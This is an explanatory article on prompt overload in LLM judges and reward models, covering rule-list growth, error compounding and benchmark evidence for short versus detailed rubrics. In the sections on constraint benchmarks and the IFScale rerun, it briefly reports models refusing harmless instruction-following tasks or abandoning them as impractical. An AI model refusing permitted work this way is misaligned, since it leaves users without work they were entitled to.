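# Prompt overload in LLM judges and reward models, and why adding rules can lower accuracy

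## What a judge prompt is and how its rule list grows

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads another model's output and returns a verdict on it. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many applications produce more text than anyone could read. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, lists uses including benchmarks, test suites that hold back a software release when output quality drops, and monitors that flag policy violations in running applications. A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward that another model is trained to maximise, in which case the judge's instructions are a reward-model prompt.

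Those instructions are ordinary text, so a builder can change what the judge looks for by editing a sentence, without any training. The usual edit is to add a rule against a bad answer that the judge let through. Prompt overload occurs when such additions lower the judge's accuracy. Builders and researchers disagree about how common it is and what to do about it, partly because they measure different things.

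### Scores, choices and yes-or-no verdicts

A judge can score one answer on a fixed scale, choose the better of two answers (a pairwise choice), or answer yes or no for each item on a list. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which surveys how researchers set up their judges, describes a common arrangement for open-ended tasks in which the judge takes one item at a time, writes a short critique, then answers true or false.

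*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing reward models and judges, includes a minimal scoring prompt. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 cases pair a user's question with four candidate answers, only one of them correct, so a judge that guesses scores 25% on those cases. The official rating prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to begin with a brief explanation, be as objective as possible, and end with a number from 1 to 10. The question and one answer follow. The prompt doesn't define depth or explain how to score an answer that is creative but inaccurate. Lail used this prompt as the baseline for an experiment that added a single sentence.

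The judge rates the four answers in separate calls and the highest rating wins, but judges often give several answers the same rating. Malik and colleagues award half a point when the correct answer ties with one other for the top. Lail counts any tie as an error. Under this rule, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, 353 of roughly 1,750 cases ended in a tie and accuracy was 71.7%. The same ratings would give a higher accuracy under the benchmark's half-point rule, so even with this tiny prompt, accuracy depends on how ties are counted.

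Asking the judge to choose an answer avoids the ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints a version of the prompt in which the judge sees all four answers and must pick one. This version keeps the six qualities and adds instructions not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length, or the assistants' names. *S2J* (2025) uses almost the same wording for two answers. Position and length are well-documented biases of LLM judges, so these instructions look like fixes for known failures, and they appear in what most people would call boilerplate.

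### Rules, calls and measures of agreement

An invented example will make the remaining terms concrete. A company runs an assistant that answers medical questions, and it builds a judge to check the answers against four rules:

- Statements about diseases and drugs are correct.
- The answer sends the user to emergency care when the symptoms call for it.
- The answer asks about age, pregnancy and other medicines before it suggests a dose.
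- The language is plain.

The judge outputs yes or no for each rule, and an answer passes if it gets four yeses. After a year of patches, the list has 20 rules.

Each item is a rule (also called a "criterion", "rubric item" or "policy clause" in papers), and together the rules form the rule list, often called a rubric or a policy. Coverage is the share of important failures that at least one rule addresses. If doctors find 50 harmful answers in a month's traffic and the rules address 35 of them, coverage is 70%.

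A judge can apply every rule in one call (joint evaluation) or make a separate call for each rule (separate evaluation). Judging 1,000 answers against 20 rules takes 1,000 calls jointly or 20,000 separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) refers to the two modes as whole-rubric and per-criterion judging. Joint evaluation is cheaper, but it allows interference, where the verdict on one rule changes because of the other rules in the prompt.

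Agreement is the share of verdicts that match a reference. A judge that applies four rules to 100 answers gives 400 verdicts, and if 360 of them match a doctor's, agreement is 90%. The reference can also be another model, or the same judge in a different setting, and then high agreement may be weak evidence that the verdicts are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rule list without any human labels made a panel of judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

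Agreement also flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the doctor and the judge each find the language plain in 90 of 100 answers, and their verdicts match on 90. Two graders who each said yes at random 90% of the time would match on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A judge that said yes to every answer would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be zero.

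Exact match, the strictest of these measures, is the share of cases in which every rule's verdict matches the reference. If the judge gets all four rules right on 80 out of 100 answers, exact match is 80%.

The same judge can score very differently on agreement, kappa and exact match. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports all three for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 2 to 32 yes-or-no rules each and 11.5 on average. The reference was the model's own verdicts from separate calls. Joint evaluation gave 88.7% agreement, a kappa of 0.775 and an exact match of only 36%. Exact match can be this low when agreement is high because every verdict in a case has to match. The experiment used at most ten rules per case, and if ten independent verdicts each matched 88.7% of the time, all ten would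 match in about 30% of cases.

### Why the list grows

In the medical example, the builder adds a fifth rule after an answer overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs. After complaints that the assistant sends everybody with a cold to a doctor, the builder adds a sixth, which says that answers should not recommend a visit for minor ailments. Each rule made sense when it was added, but the sixth works against the one about emergency care.

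An explicit list also causes some of its own growth. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rule-based judging, points out that once judges have a list of what to attend to, they are free to ignore everything else. Judging then fails on a quality the list omits, and the obvious fix is to add another rule.

The best counts of this growth come from related kinds of prompt rather than judge prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 changed prompts in 243 software repositories. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals 8.8%. Only 21.9% of the commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, mentioned the prompt. Some edits left contradictions. One prompt required chapters that were "not short" but later included the instruction "Keep it short!" The team confirmed only 15 such inconsistencies,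 about one per hundred changed prompts, although a language model did the first screening and may have missed others.

Files that instruct coding agents grow the same way. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that these files change mainly through small additions. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions across 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

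Chakrabarti argues that rule lists grow because adding an instruction takes almost no effort, while deleting one safely requires knowing why somebody wrote it. Testing is a poor substitute for knowing the reason. Suppose two of the medical rules both guard against overdoses. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lets the overdoses through. To be certain that a deletion is safe, a maintainer would have to test every subset of the list, and 20 rules have 2^20 subsets, a little over a million, so the old rules stay. Of the instructions that did disappear, 67.2% were removed in wholesale rewrites, and in the files whose first rewrite Chakrabarti could follow, the list grew faster after the rewrite than before it.

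Verdicts are easy to compare with labelled cases, which gives the builder of a judge an advantage over the owner of a coding file. The rule list may therefore grow more slowly where someone keeps a set of labelled cases, but these counts can't show whether it does.

Even a well-tested judge needs revising. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call it "judge drift" when a fixed judge loses agreement with people because the cases reaching it have changed. They let software revise a judge's prompt up to six times over a stream of 500 conversation turns. One of their five revision methods, SIMBA, adds a new rule or updates the worked examples at every step, so automated revision can pile up rules just as people do. Another rewrites the whole rule list and keeps the new version only if it scores best on a test batch. Kleinkop and colleagues also warn that correcting known failures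 can make the judge fail on cases it used to handle well.

### Criteria drift

An early study found that people building judges do not always know in advance what a good answer is, so patching a prompt is not always a matter of writing down something they forgot. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) recruited nine practitioners who had already built applications on language models. Each received 100 outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose task was to extract up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The participants thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades on sample outputs, and picks the automated checks that best match those grades.

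The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they found out what those criteria were as they graded. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria when they met a new type of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one participant, trying to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count.

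New criteria lengthen the list directly. Reinterpreting existing criteria causes a problem that is harder to notice, because grades from the start of a session follow a standard that the grader has since dropped. One participant twice marked an acceptable output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A builder who measures agreement with labels like these is partly measuring agreement with the outdated standard.

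The study was small, the sessions were short, most participants had no time for a second round, and nobody deployed the result. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as exam papers come in. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot, reports a similar change when subject experts reviewed the criteria. The experts made the guiding statements more descriptive, which can lengthen a prompt without adding a rule.

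### Three meanings of "worse"

Someone at the medical company complains that the judge is worse with 20 rules than it was with four. They may mean that single verdicts are less accurate, with the judge now getting the emergency-care rule right 90% of the time instead of 95%. This is the simplest form of prompt overload, and detecting it requires comparing verdicts on the same rule before and after the other rules were added.

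The complaint may instead be that the judge gets all its verdicts right less often. This can happen even if its accuracy on each rule stays the same. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the exact-match rate, the share of cases where every verdict is right, is 81% with four rules and 36% with twenty.

The company may care most about the overall pass-or-fail verdict, and find that this verdict agrees less with its doctors. The way the judge's answers are combined matters as much as the answers themselves. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, examine the case where an output must satisfy every rule. Ten rules that each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs will together pass only about 60% of them, even though no single rule looks faulty. In their own experiment, which graded reports on cloud security, a model-written list of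 rules passed 5.6% of the correct reports. Allowing one "no" per report raised that to 69.4% without any change in the judge's answers. Weights can also change the result. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example with two travel plans and a fixed set of yes-or-no verdicts, where one weighting favours the first plan by 0.70 to 0.30 and another favours the second by the same margin.

The overall verdict can also improve while verdicts on individual rules get worse, if the new rules catch dangerous answers that the old list didn't address. A badly chosen test set can also hide a decline in accuracy. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, the judge using the list that made it fail nearly every correct report also caught 98.6% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where nine in ten reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced set.

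Builders with a list of 20 rules tend to favor one of three approaches. Some would shorten the list, because each extra rule may lower accuracy on the rest. Others would write the rules in more detail, because a judge can interpret vague rules differently from what the builder meant. A third group would keep all 20 and check each in a separate call, so that no rule can affect another, and pay for the extra calls.

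## The case for short rule lists

Whoever adds a twenty-first rule to the medical judge can point to the bad answer that made it necessary. The harm is harder to see because it affects how well the judge applies the other 20 rules. Suppose the new rule targets a mistake that occurs in 1% of answers, and adding it lowers the judge's accuracy on each older rule by half a percentage point. Across 1,000 answers, the new rule can catch at most ten mistakes. The judge also gives 20,000 verdicts on the older rules, and half a percent of those is 100 new errors, so it gets worse overall even if the new rule works perfectly.

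People who favour short lists can still think some rules are worth adding. A rule that catches a fatal dose may well be worth a hundred wrong verdicts about plain language. But they argue that a rule against a rare and minor failure is worth adding only if it barely lowers accuracy on the other rules. In this invented example, it breaks even only if it lowers accuracy on each older rule by less than 0.05 of a percentage point. Whether real rules have so small an effect has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from models that write text under many instructions, not from models that judge it.

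### Compounding and overload

The exact-match figures worked out earlier for the medical judge assume n independent verdicts, each right with probability p, so that

P(all n verdicts right) = p^n

A judge that gets each of ten verdicts right 92.6% of the time gets all ten right in only about 46% of cases. To get every verdict right in 90% of cases, a judge with ten rules needs about 99% accuracy on each rule, and one with 20 needs 99.5%, so doubling the list halves the error rate a builder can tolerate on each rule.

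In this formula, no rule affects another. A judge that checks each rule in a separate call with the same 92.6% accuracy also gets every verdict right in 46% of cases, so compounding is not evidence of prompt overload. It is still a reason to keep lists short when an application needs every verdict to be right. However, the gain is partly illusory, because deleting a rule prevents wrong verdicts on it but also stops the judge from catching the failures it covered.

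Overload lowers p, and compounding magnifies the loss. For small changes, the relative loss in p^n is about n times the relative loss in p. With 20 rules, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 94% lowers exact match from 36% to 29%. A builder who looks only at agreement could easily dismiss that one-point drop as noise.

The formula p^n makes the simplifying assumption that errors on different rules are independent. If a judge misreads an answer and gets several rules wrong at once, those errors spoil one case instead of several, so the true joint rate is higher than p^n. In the extreme case, where all the verdicts are right or wrong together, the joint rate is p. The formula is still a useful check on experiments that report only joint success, since a drop in that figure can come from compounding, from lower accuracy on each rule, or from both.

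### Writing under many instructions

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, built ManyIFEval, a benchmark that can separate the two effects. It has 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and each task appears with one to ten instructions. The instructions cover features such as keywords, length, bullet points, letter case and punctuation, and a program checks every one. The researchers left out combinations of instructions that contradict each other. All ten models they tested did worse as the number of instructions rose.

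*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed 94% of instructions when given one at a time and 85% when given ten at once. The share of answers that followed every instruction fell from 94% to 21%. If accuracy on each instruction had stayed at 94%, about 54% of answers would have followed all ten (0.94^10). At 85%, the same formula gives 20%, close to the observed 21%. Compounding thus explains about 40 points of the fall, and lower accuracy on each instruction explains the other 33.

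Many production prompts contain more than ten instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 500, using much simpler rules. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes a list of exact words taken from company filings. The list grows from 10 to 500 words in steps of ten, with five random draws at each step, and a program counts how many of the words appear. If a model returned a bare list of words or an incoherent report, the researchers asked it again.

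Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models and saw three patterns of decline in accuracy. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, stayed almost perfect until some threshold, then dropped. Others declined at a roughly steady rate. The weakest lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off near the bottom, which the researchers call exponential decline.

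| Model | Shape | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | linear | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | exponential | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

These percentages are the average share of words included, so compounding doesn't affect them, and the decline is a real fall in p. They also show how much the case for short lists depends on the model. In 2025, someone using Llama 4 Scout had good reason to worry about 50 rules, but someone using o3 didn't, at least for rules this simple.

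In most errors, the models left a word out altogether instead of using a variant of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability", and this imbalance grew with the length of the list. The models also made more errors on words late in the list than on early ones, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. Builders usually patch a prompt by adding rules to the end, so a model may be most likely to drop the newest rules in a very long list.

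Eliav (2026) tested whether a better layout would help in *Prompt Design at Scale*. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every list: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav presented the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and placed them either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user's message.

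Layout made little difference to the collapse. By 80 rules, essentially no essay was perfect, for any model in any format. No format was reliably best. One open-weight model, Qwen 35B, scored 4.8 points higher with plain text than with markdown at 160 rules. Moving the rules into the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

Eliav reports joint success, which falls as rules are added even if accuracy on each rule stays the same. The table below helps show how much of the collapse is due to this compounding, using the figures for Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the five models at ten rules. The last column gives the joint success expected if accuracy on each rule had stayed at its ten-rule level.

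| Rules | Perfect essays, measured | Perfect essays if only compounding were at work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% |
| 80 | 0% | 59.9% |

If anything, the gap between the columns understates the effect of adding rules. The essays got worse as the list grew, even though the average rule got easier. The five fixed rules are harder than the word rules, and they make up half the list at ten rules but only a sixteenth at 80.

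### Five or six constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, combines up to 12 constraints in one prompt, drawn from 36 types. A prompt with four might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check every constraint and filter out combinations that no text could satisfy. Vasileva tested 15 models, with 369,753 checks in total.

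With k constraints in the prompt, the average pass rate on each one was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Vasileva fitted this curve to results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. Each added constraint lowered the pass rates of the others by about 8% of their current value. At eight constraints, models satisfied any given one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The rate of satisfying every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15.

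Vasileva looked for pairs of constraints that clash and found almost none. Failures were close to independent, except that an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count. She concludes that choosing constraints carefully doesn't avoid the collapse, and that only better accuracy on each constraint helps. This doesn't explain why the pass rate for each constraint falls as more are added. If a model satisfies a constraint 72% of the time alone and 41% of the time in a group of eight, the other constraints together have lowered its pass rate, even if no single one is responsible.

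She also tried some simple alternatives to a shorter list, on three models each. Telling the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having the model correct its own answer in a second pass, or taking the best of five attempts, let it handle one or two more constraints. The gain from five attempts was only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have given, because a model tends to repeat the same failure.

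The p^n formula works badly with a p averaged over the whole panel, because the models differ widely and the strong ones contribute most of the joint successes. Raising the 41% average to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% Vasileva measured. Some failures also had little to do with following many rules at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer in about half of the possible cases they failed. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked second when its output limit was 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but tenth when the limit was 4,096, because it used up its tokens on reasoning before it got to the answer. A judge that writes a critique for each of 20 rules could run out of tokens the same way, and a builder might blame the rules for a problem caused by the output limit.

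### Has the limit moved?

The limit on how many instructions a model can follow has risen a lot for keywords. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, reran IFScale and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three models from the original study produced much the same curves as before. Newer models included all 500 words every time, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find where they fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

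The models also failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a polite message that the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many prompts outright, apparently because a long list of random words is likely to contain a few that together set off a safety filter.

Arize concludes that developers can now write prompts with 2,000 instructions, though it acknowledges that its test covers only the inclusion of named items. Yet the same model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven constraints in Vasileva's test. The results differ partly because of scoring. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50 of them, and would fail under Vasileva's all-or-nothing measure. The rest of the difference comes from the kind of rule. A keyword can go anywhere and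 satisfies its rule once it appears, whereas any later sentence can break an exact sentence count. Vasileva found the same split within her own benchmark, where compliance with structural constraints fell twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary constraints.

Newer models can also follow more of the harder rules at once, but the numbers are much smaller. On Vasileva's test, joint success fell below 50% at two constraints for GPT-5.2, three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's models, that point rose from two constraints with Claude 4.5 Sonnet to six with Claude 4.7 Opus. The newest models in any of these experiments date from mid-2026, so today's limits are probably higher. A fixed limit such as "no more than ten rules" is a poor guide because it goes out of date within months and the right number depends heavily on what the rules require.

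### Stating every requirement at once

The rules in these benchmarks, such as avoiding the letter "e", are artificial. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, used requirements closer to what developers write. They collected 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts, brainstorming and the analysis of real errors, and they kept only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Scripts and LLM judges checked the outputs, and the LLM judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time on a sample.

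The models met the requirements 98.7% of the time when each was stated alone. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open-weight model, met 79.7%. Compliance fell by more than five points on average for only 37.5% of the requirements, but the models almost stopped meeting some of those. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Some requirements conflicted, but Yang and colleagues found many large drops with no obvious conflict to explain them.

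They then used software to choose which requirements to state. It searched for the combination that met the most requirements overall, counting those left out of the prompt. The resulting prompts were 41 to 45% shorter and did 3.8% better on average than prompts that stated 19 requirements. This is the best result in favour of short lists because the shorter prompts satisfied more of what the developer wanted, including requirements they didn't contain.

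Searching for requirements to leave out works because models meet many of them without being told. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues left requirements out without such a search, success on them fell by 22.6% on average, more than the loss from putting 19 requirements in one prompt. The two losses were measured on different sets of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that shortening a list at random will usually do harm. Unstated requirements were also more likely than stated ones to stop being met when the model was updated.

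Whether a judge needs a particular rule depends on what the judge returns. A judge that gives one overall score may well penalise a rude answer without a rule about rudeness, so that rule could be removed. But if a judge answers yes or no for each item, removing the rule means that rudeness gets no verdict.

### Evidence from judges

The most direct advice on the length of a judge's prompt is in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a pair of open-weight models trained to label content according to a policy in the prompt. A policy is a whole rule list for one type of harm, such as spam, with definitions and examples. The guide puts the best length for a policy at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, though it says the models still give reasonable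 output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. It also says that putting several policies in one prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", and recommends that developers experiment with adding and removing policies.

OpenAI built the judge and watched it work, so its advice carries some weight. But the guide attributes the optimum only to "early testing" and doesn't show how accuracy changes with length, so readers can't tell whether a 1,200-token policy lowers accuracy by half a point or by ten points. The guide's own sample spam policy appears to be well over 600 tokens. OpenAI also warns that a policy can be too short to give the model enough detail, and some moderation experiments have found that more policy text raised accuracy.

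The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives the models' accuracy when they received several policies at once. OpenAI counted a case as correct only if the labels for all the policies matched the reference. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 43.6%, OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and an internal safety model scored 52.2%.

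The report does not state how many policies were in the prompt, so we can infer little about overload from the score. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each. With five policies it would be about 86%, and with 20 about 96%. The report also doesn't give results for the same cases with one policy at a time, which would be needed to show that the extra policies lowered accuracy. It does show that joint accuracy can rise without a shorter prompt, since the model from which OpenAI trained the larger safeguard model scored 32.5% on the same test.

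Further evidence comes from Harada and colleagues, who had GPT-4o judge some of their benchmark's answers to justify checking them with programs instead. With five instructions, 57.4% of answers followed all of them according to the programs, but the judge passed 81.5%. With ten, the programs passed 21.3% and the judge passed 65.7%, about three times as many as it should have.

The share of bad answers grew from 43% at five instructions to 79% at ten. Even if the judge passed every good answer, it must have passed at least 57% of the bad ones at five instructions and 56% at ten. By that measure, it was about equally lenient at both lengths, and the gap widened because more of the answers were bad, not because the longer list made the judge worse.

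The results still hint at a decline in the judge's accuracy on each instruction. The answers seem to be GPT-4o's own, and its accuracy figures suggest that a bad answer broke about 1.9 instructions on average when there were ten and about 1.2 when there were five. More faults give a judge more chances to catch one, so a judge with steady accuracy on each instruction should have passed fewer bad answers at ten instructions than at five. This is a rough estimate from summary figures, and it assumes that errors are independent. GPT-4o may also have been lenient towards its own writing, or bad at counting words and characters regardless of the number of instructions.

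### From writing to judging

A writer has to produce one text that satisfies all the rules together, while a judge answers questions about an existing text. This difference undermines much of the evidence for short lists, because each new rule can make writing harder even for a perfect writer.

In Harada and colleagues' second benchmark, models write Python programs that must follow up to six style rules, one of which limits lines to 79 characters. Kutomanov points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed that rule 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% and 20% of the time alongside the other five. Some of those rules require extra text, such as a licence notice and a description of each function, and every added line is another chance to exceed the limit. These results don't show how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from a harder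 task. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a judge, because a licence notice doesn't make the lines in a finished file harder to measure.

IFScale has a similar flaw. Listing 500 words is trivial, and the difficulty comes from fitting them into a coherent report. At 500 words, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. A judge checking whether 500 words appear in a finished report would find the job tedious, but checking for one word wouldn't make it harder to check for another.

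Kutomanov designed an experiment to remove this problem. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Every rule affects only its own words, so following one never makes it harder to follow another, and a program can compute the single correct output. The rules are independent, as they are in joint evaluation, where answering "yes" on one rule doesn't restrict the judge's answers on the others.

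Accuracy still fell as the number of rules grew. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. So a growing list can hurt a model even when the rules don't compete for space in the output, which is the strongest support here for extending the argument to judges. But this result comes from one small, dated model doing a different job. Each request involved over 200 replacements on average, which the model made by looking up words in a list. A judge applies each medical rule once, and the hard part is deciding whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as sending the user to emergency care.

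The evidence from writing tasks applies more to judges that return one overall score than to judges that return a checklist. The models in IFScale failed mostly by leaving words out, and nothing in a report forces a model to go back for a word it missed. Similarly, a judge that returns a single score for 20 rules can skip half of them without the output showing it. Skipping a rule is harder when the judge must print a verdict beside each one, although it can still give a careless verdict.

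The medical conversations described earlier give more direct evidence. Joint evaluation changed more than one in ten of Qwen3-32B's verdicts, though the text being judged stayed the same. Some of those changes may have been corrections. The figure alone also doesn't establish whether the number of rules or the length of the prompt caused them.

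## The case for detailed rules

Suppose the medical company's judge returns one overall score, and the company deletes the rule that an answer must ask about age, pregnancy and other medicines before it suggests a dose. The judge then has to use its default standard for a good answer, and it may well give a high score to a polite, accurate reply that gives the dose in the first line. It will tend to repeat this mistake on every similar answer.

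People who favour detailed rules consider a missing rule more harmful than a crowded prompt. Some of the errors from a crowded prompt are random, so a builder can reduce them by running the judge several times and averaging the results. A missing rule causes systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove. For example, a judge whose prompt omits the company's policy on doses can misjudge the same answer every time. Shortening the rest of the prompt won't help, because the remaining rules don't contain the policy.

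There is evidence that judges are bad at working out missing rules for themselves. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for rule-based judging, compares judges that write their own rules with judges that receive rules written by people. The judges did worse with their own rules, and extra computation at the time of judging didn't close the gap.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judges (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) grade the same answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges graded with the full marking scheme, with only the official answer, and with no guidance. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full scheme, 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with no guidance.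 Without guidance, scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks.

The damage depended on whether a judge could work out the answer unaided. The judges still told good answers from bad on a mathematics question, but on questions that can only be graded against the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of its former size. Higher reasoning effort recovered little of the loss. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from the full-scheme consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

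No person marked these answers, so the experiment measures consistency more than correctness. It also partly supports the case for short prompts. The judges needed the official answer, which they couldn't supply themselves, but as long as they had it, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference.

### One extra sentence

Lail added one sentence, specific to the category of the case, to the RewardBench 2 rating prompt, which otherwise names only general qualities. For mathematics, Lail told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer, and for safety, on whether the answer refuses harmful requests. Lail fixed the wording of all five sentences before running the experiment, so they could not have been tuned to the results. The judge, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off, rated each answer once.

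| Category | Cases | Original prompt | With the added sentence | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 76.4% | 77.9% | +1.5 |
| Focus | 495 | 70.1% | 72.3% | +2.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.2% | 73.2% | +12.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 159 | 34.0% | 32.1% | −1.9 |
| Safety | 441 | 87.3% | 90.6% | +3.3 |
| All | 1,753 | 71.7% | 74.7% | +3.0 |

The overall gain is about 52 more correct cases. About 22 of them are in mathematics, which makes up only a tenth of the benchmark. The original prompt already mentioned accuracy, so the mathematics sentence mainly made it the top priority. Without that sentence, a long, well-explained solution with the wrong result could earn a high rating for depth and detail.

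The drop on precise instruction following is about three cases, well within the noise. This category tests whether an answer obeys constraints in the user's request, such as a required format. The judge's prompt already contained those constraints, so the sentence may have provided no new information.

Each overall figure has a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way, and the two intervals overlap, but the gain is probably real. When Lail averaged eight ratings per answer, which removed most of the ties that count as errors here, the sentence still raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain, because showing the judge a good answer from an unrelated category, along with its score, raised single-rating accuracy by only 0.7 points. Adding more text also didn't always help. With eight ratings per answer, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.6% when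 Lail added a scored example of a bad answer to the sentence, though a difference that small could be chance.

GPT-5.4 might have checked the mathematics without a reminder if its reasoning mode had been on, and the gain might then have been smaller. Lail left this question for later work.

A more serious limitation is that the judge's prompt for each case included only the sentence written for that case's category, never all five. A company with mixed traffic would have to include all five in every prompt or choose the rules for each case. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adding relevant rules than for using long lists of them.

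### More complete policies

Content moderation is a better test of longer lists. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) worked with moderators at a large music platform to label 2,115 playlist requests. They had GPT-4o mini sort the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and "not violating", with a policy for each category in the prompt. They used five versions of these policies, from one-line descriptions to full guidelines, to imitate how a platform's rules grow.

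The shortest hate policy is 39 words long and covers requests that incite violence or hatred against people because of traits such as race, religion or disability. Longer versions mention calls for violence, then calls for exclusion and dehumanising statements. The fullest also covers slurs and the glorification of hate groups. The versions aren't strictly cumulative, since the clause on slurs appears in the second, is missing from the next two and returns in the last.

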